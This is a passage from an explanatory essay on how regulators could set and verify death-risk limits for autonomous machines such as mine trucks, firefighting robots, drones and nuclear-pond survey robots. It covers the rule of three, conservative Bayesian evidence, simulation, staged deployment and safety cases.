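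The case for calling these workers bystanders is that people can accept only the risks they know about. The two operators in the near miss thought the trucks couldn't move. The driver of the water cart had no part in directing the truck, and nobody had told him about the new junction. He may have agreed to work among trucks whose drivers he could call on the radio, but that doesn't mean he accepted trucks that follow a map he can't fully see. Some controllers work in Perth, as the regulator notes in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, so they make decisions about a risk they don't share. If most mines in a region use driverless trucks, a worker who objects to them may have to leave to find another job.

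Workers near an autonomous machine face some risks that they accept and can control, and others that resemble the risks to the public. A technician who suspends an autonomous truck's operation and then climbs aboard has accepted a risk that she understands and can control. If another truck leaves its lane and hits her, she is in much the same position as a pedestrian. It therefore seems better to classify each exposure than each worker. A regulator could allow a somewhat higher limit for risks that workers understand and can control, and apply the limit for the public to hidden faults in the software.

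But even full consent would not justify leaving workers out when counting a system's harms. Truck drivers also accepted the risks of their job, and their safety is one of the main reasons for automating it. An assessment that counts the drivers' deaths a driverless truck prevents must also count the technicians' deaths it causes.

A rule that protects only uninvolved people can exclude these deaths. Under the European drone rules' test of who is involved, a mine closed to the public would have no uninvolved people in the pit once every worker had signed a consent form. The trucks would meet any limit on bystander deaths even if they killed a technician every year. The rule would also give the mine no reason to reduce recoveries from 200 to 20.

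Such a rule could make a machine more dangerous overall. Suppose driverless trucks cross a public road, and engineers make them stop whenever their sensors are uncertain. The stops prevent 0.001 bystander deaths a year but lead to 300 extra recoveries, which cause 0.003 technician deaths at the earlier rate. A regulator who counted only bystanders would approve the change, although it causes three deaths for every one it prevents. A workplace inspector could require safer recoveries, but the best solution might be to change when the trucks stop, and the other regulator has just approved that part of the design.

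## Showing that a machine meets the standard

To judge those extra stops, a regulator would have to know how many deaths they prevent and how many they cause. At 0.003 technician deaths a year, the mine would have one death about every 330 years, so nobody could measure that rate by counting deaths.

A limit that nobody can check gives little protection, because dangerous machines pass as easily as safe ones. Suppose a regulator allows one death per million hours. One robot just meets this limit, while another kills someone every 10,000 hours on average. If each works 1,000 hours in its first year, the second still has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody, so the regulator would probably see no deaths from either robot and approve both.

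### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the highest death rate that is still plausible after a record without deaths. If a robot kills people at a steady rate of *r* per hour, its chance of working *n* hours without killing anyone is about e^(−*r* × *n*). By convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one for which

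e^(−*r* × *n*) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *r* × *n* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

The *rule of three* estimates how high the true rate of an event could be when the event has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations. By this rule, after 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

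A robot has to work for 3 million hours without killing anyone to show that it causes fewer than one death per million hours. Ten robots working 100 hours a year each would need 3,000 years. If one person died during the trial, the upper limit on the estimated death rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of hours worked, according to *First time seeing a rare event*. The robots would then need 4,700 years. Even a robot that is safe enough can fail this test. One that causes exactly one death per million hours on average has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million hours without a death, and one that is ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance.

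*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" means a clean record would have at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean that the robot is 95 per cent likely to be safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to state how likely she thought the robot was to be safe before it started work.

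Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026. That distance would show parity on deaths only if nobody had died and Waymo's routes were as dangerous as American roads in general. Fire robots are unlikely to build up a comparable record.

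Small improvements on human performance are the hardest to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of autonomous cars would need to drive 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that it causes 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers do, and 215 billion miles to have the same chance of showing a 5 per cent improvement.

### When past jobs don't predict the next one

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule of three assumes independent events with a constant probability. Hazardous work rarely meets these conditions. Suppose a city buys a robot to fight fires in occupied flats. The robot has fought 1,000 fires without killing anyone, but 950 were in empty warehouses and only 50 in occupied flats, so almost all the city's evidence comes from warehouses. The upper limit on the risk of a death is 3 in 1,000 for all the fires together, but 3 in 50, or 6 per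 cent per fire, for flats alone.

One remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for learned components in autonomous vehicles. This shows differences that a single estimate would obscure, but it leaves less evidence for each estimate.

Repeated jobs can also be too similar to count as separate tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may not be independent, a record without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. A long run of successes may partly reflect the similarity of the tests. For example, if a robot clears the same training yard 500 times, those runs arguably amount to a single test.

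Software updates cause a similar problem. Hours worked before an update count in full only if the developer can show that the update made nothing worse. A company that repairs faults quickly, as a regulator would want, may never have a long record for the version it is using.

### Evidence from smaller failures

Deaths are too rare to count, so assessors look at events that sometimes lead to them. In a reply to the RAND study, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and air bags would still keep most driverless-car crashes from being fatal.

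Restricting where a drone flies can greatly reduce the flight time needed to show that it meets the standard. Over a district with 100 people per square kilometre, the drone in the earlier example meets the limit of one death per million hours if it crashes no more than once per 1,000 hours. Ten drones, each flying 100 hours a year, could demonstrate that crash rate in three years without a crash. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, they would need 300 years without a crash to show that they meet the same limit.

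Crash data can also give clear comparisons between machines and people. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Estimating deaths from crashes is less reliable, because machines may have different kinds of crash from people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, allowing for uncertainty about which crashes would appear in police records. If a firefighting robot rarely bumps into anything but sometimes pushes over a wall, the number of bumps is a poor guide to how many people it will kill.

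Near misses are harder to interpret than crashes. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a robot with a dozer blade makes a sensor error both when it stops for drifting smoke and when it fails to stop for a person. If the log doesn't distinguish the two, an assessor can't tell how often the robot endangers someone.

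Engineers can also test components separately and combine the results. If a blade's controller fails once per 10,000 hours, and its emergency stop fails 1 time in 1,000, the blade should run out of control once per 10 million hours. A laboratory could test 100 controllers at once and collect 30,000 hours of evidence in under two weeks. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If water that gets into the controller also gets into the emergency stop, the true rate could be close to once per 10,000 hours. Component tests also miss accidents in which every part works as designed, like the near miss with the two mine trucks.

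### Simulation, proof and test courses

Testing an unproven robot near people can be dangerous. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) argue in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* that this makes simulation and code analysis more important for robots than for other software. A simulator can run huge numbers of fires quickly, including ones too dangerous to light for a test, but it can't reveal a danger that its programmers left out.

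Researchers have begun to measure how much simulation can add to real-world testing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how a large number of simulated trials can supplement a small number of real ones without giving false confidence. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robots that learn to handle objects, one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but gives no reduction when they are unrelated.

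The review also describes a protocol of 50 real trials per task. Fifty successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of 6 per cent. That result is useful for a robot that stacks cups, but far from sufficient for one that works beside people. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) stops testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which reduces the number of trials needed to compare two robots by up to 70 per cent. Even if the same reduction were possible for deaths, it would only shorten the 3,000 years to 900.

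A mathematical proof can cover every case within a model. Engineers might prove that a program never moves a machine's blade while its sensor reports a person nearby, but this doesn't prove that the sensor will detect that person. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and, in its emergency mode, halts and waits for recovery. A proof that it always halts is valuable, but anyone who goes in to recover it may still be exposed to radiation.

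*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends combining proof, simulation and physical tests, and using the results of each to correct the others. It also recommends placing a simpler "governor" between a learned component and the motors, so engineers can check the governor thoroughly even if they can't fully analyse what the component has learned.

A standard test course lets a regulator compare robots under the same conditions, as the cargo container does for bridge drones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a competition run by the US standards institute NIST in a simulated warehouse. Researchers used the competition to check continuously whether a robot kept its distance from a human operator. The workshop report lists moving from the competition to real factories as an open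 problem. Developers also learn what is on a course, so good results may show only that a robot can complete that course.

### Restrictions and wider permission in stages

Restricting where a robot works can reduce the evidence its operator needs. Clearing the streets around a fire from 10,000 people per square kilometre to 100 reduces the evidence needed for the drone from 300,000 crash-free hours to 3,000. An inspector can also check the restriction by looking at the barriers. However, somebody has to keep people out during an emergency, when residents may run back for their pets.

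A regulator can then relax the restrictions gradually as confidence grows. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this approach, with monitoring continuing after deployment. A first stage without deaths is weak evidence by itself, because after 1,000 such hours the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per 1,000 hours, according to the rule of three. The robot has to start where its mistakes can't kill anyone, and the regulator needs other reasons to believe that it will behave equally well closer to people.

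*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor include those other reasons. She states how confident she is before the trial, then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. Suppose that, from design records and laboratory tests, she is 80 per cent confident that a robot causes at most one death per 10 million hours. In the worst case, there is a 20 per cent chance that it causes slightly more than one death per million hours. To become 95 per cent confident that the robot meets the limit of one death per million hours, she needs about 1.7 million hours without a death, or about 830,000 if she starts 90 per cent confident.

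The ten robots would need 830 years to reach even the lower figure. Prior evidence therefore matters more than the trial, and the strength of the conclusion depends on how good the assessor's reasons were for her initial confidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a more modest approach, confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed. The assessor predicts safe operation for only a limited period ahead, and the operator extends the robot's use in stages as the record grows.

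### Safety cases

An operator with test results, simulations, proofs and restrictions still has to explain why together they justify calling the machine safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It begins with a claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Britain's defence laboratory that show how to argue that an autonomous system with learned components is acceptably safe. The argument rests on three claims: that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them as its software and surroundings change.

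The templates also include *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some suggest that the claim is false, while others show only that the evidence for it is weak. If the claim is that a robot detects people, a report that it failed to stop for a child would be the first kind, and the discovery that every test used adults would be the second. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the original. This is sensible, because the company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the machine.

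Requirements have to be testable, which is difficult for learned components. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a clear threshold of acceptability or fully justifying any shortfall. Yet one of their own high-level requirements, "The system shall limit the risk of injury or death for non-involved persons", does not specify how low the risk must be, so almost any robot could meet it until someone adds a number. It also leaves out operators and mechanics, although the templates elsewhere recommend considering users, maintainers and the general public.

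A safety case can't set the acceptable level of risk. In Britain, HSE's limits and the ALARP test help to set it, but where regulators have no such criteria, the operator may have to justify the remaining risk ad hoc, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*. Two operators could then present equally careful arguments for very different levels of risk.

### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

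*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) works through the example of a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond more than 10 metres deep holding spent reactor fuel. The robot might splash contaminated water, break down where nobody can retrieve it, or ignite hydrogen at the surface. The example focuses on collisions with the pond or its contents.

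A collision would give a nearby worker a dose of less than 2 millisieverts and the public none. The safety case therefore covers remaining workers as well as bystanders, and it has no rule excluding workers who agreed to take part. According to the safety case, the risk is tolerable once the robot has suitable protection, and further precautions would take too much money and time. Using that time to empty the pond would reduce the existing danger sooner.

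Anderson and Dennis offer two kinds of protection. The simpler one surrounds the robot with whiskers like a cat's, which trip a switch that cuts power to the propellers when they touch something. The more sophisticated one steers the robot away from obstacles. It adds a second sensor and a set of rules that can be verified mathematically, because engineers can't yet support a safety claim for the robot's learned image classifier. Engineers could already use the whiskers, but the tools needed to verify the steering system were not yet mature enough.

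The full safety case assumes up to four dangerous failures a year, and whiskers that fail to prevent an accident 1 time in 10,000. The expected frequency is

4 × 1/10,000 = 0.0004 accidents a year,

or one every 2,500 years. The verified system, with an assumed failure rate of 3 in 10,000, gives one accident about every 830 years. The cruder device is therefore safer on these assumptions, and it is much easier to test. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30,000 successful touches to support the 1 in 10,000 figure. A test rig that pressed a whisker every ten seconds would finish in three and a half days, although it would not show how the switches age in a radioactive pond. The safety case itself concedes that this reliability would be hard to achieve.

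The benefits are the most debatable part of the example. A survey would let workers find the most important material quickly and spend less time beside the pond. But the first robot might not collect useful data, and it could become radioactive waste. Anderson and Dennis allow an operator to argue that a prototype's long-term benefits outweigh its immediate disadvantages, even if another tool would be better for the current task.

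That argument resembles the one about the harm done by waiting for safer cars. It is reasonable if the operator can say what the prototype will be used to learn and who will use the knowledge. Without those details, it could justify almost any experiment, and the workers who run the risk today may have retired before anyone benefits. A regulator could require the operator to name the expected result in advance and stop the trial if it doesn't appear.

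### Robots with learned components

More recent work keeps the structure of a safety case but allows for changes during the robot's life. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that a benchmark score is not enough to justify deploying a robot whose behavior is learned. According to the paper, the operator needs an explicit argument about where the robot may work, how close people may come and how it recovers from mistakes, and must revise that argument after accidents and near misses.

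The assumptions behind a safety case need as much attention as the software. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), the safety case for a nuclear inspection robot assumes a detailed map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the room and stable radiation levels. If the radiation rises, much of the evidence may no longer apply, even if the software hasn't changed.

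*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* shows that the evidence still falls short for hazardous work. Engineers have models, simulations and tests of whether a drone that finds and sprays building fires behaves as designed, but they still have to deal with uncertain vision, show that the learned sensing is reliable and obtain permission to operate. For a mine inspection drone that can return on its own after losing its signal, workshop participants wanted stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions. For nuclear inspection, the paper describes a separate safety system that runs alongside the robot's controls, much like the governor.

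### Which standard is easiest to check

The rule of three also shows how much evidence each standard requires. With the invented ledger for 100,000 jobs, in which human crews cause 21 deaths in total and one among bystanders, it gives these figures:

| Standard | Deaths allowed per 100,000 jobs | Jobs needed without a counted death |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level, total | 21 | 14,000 |
| Human-level, bystanders separately | 1 | 300,000 |
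| Stricter, a tenth of the total | 2.1 | 143,000 |
| Stricter, a tenth for bystanders | 0.1 | 3 million |
| Bystander-only, fixed ceiling | 10 | 30,000 |

The human-level standard is the easiest to check when it applies to the total, because including the crews' own deaths makes the limit so high. But the ledger's robot, which causes only 5 deaths per 100,000 jobs, would still have only an even chance of completing 14,000 jobs without a death. A longer trial that allowed for some deaths would be less likely to reject it through bad luck.

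Both the human-level and stricter standards also require a reliable human record. Kalra and Paddock warn that the human benchmark for driving is an estimate and changes over time. The problem is much worse for rare harms. If crews killed one bystander in 100,000 jobs, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. The robot's 5 deaths might be more than a hundred times the human rate or slightly below it. No amount of testing the robot would settle which, because the uncertainty is in the human rate.

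A fixed limit on the risk to bystanders avoids this difficulty because the assessor needs only the machine's record. Instead of counting deaths, the assessor can often estimate the risk from the number of crashes and the number of people nearby. But if the limit is as low as one death per million hours, a small fleet still cannot log enough hours to prove directly that it meets the limit.

How hard it is to measure harm to the people served depends on the job. A fire service would need results from several hundred robot rescues and several hundred crew rescues, in similar buildings, to find out whether robots save 50 per cent of trapped residents when crews would save 60 per cent. It could learn some of this sooner by timing crews and robots as they search for dummies in a training building.

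The evidence is much easier to get for bridge inspection. If a drone and its reviewers find 60 known cracks in a row, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate is below 5 per cent for cracks of that kind. A laboratory might complete such a test in a few weeks, but an aviation authority that considers only the risk to bystanders has no reason to require it.
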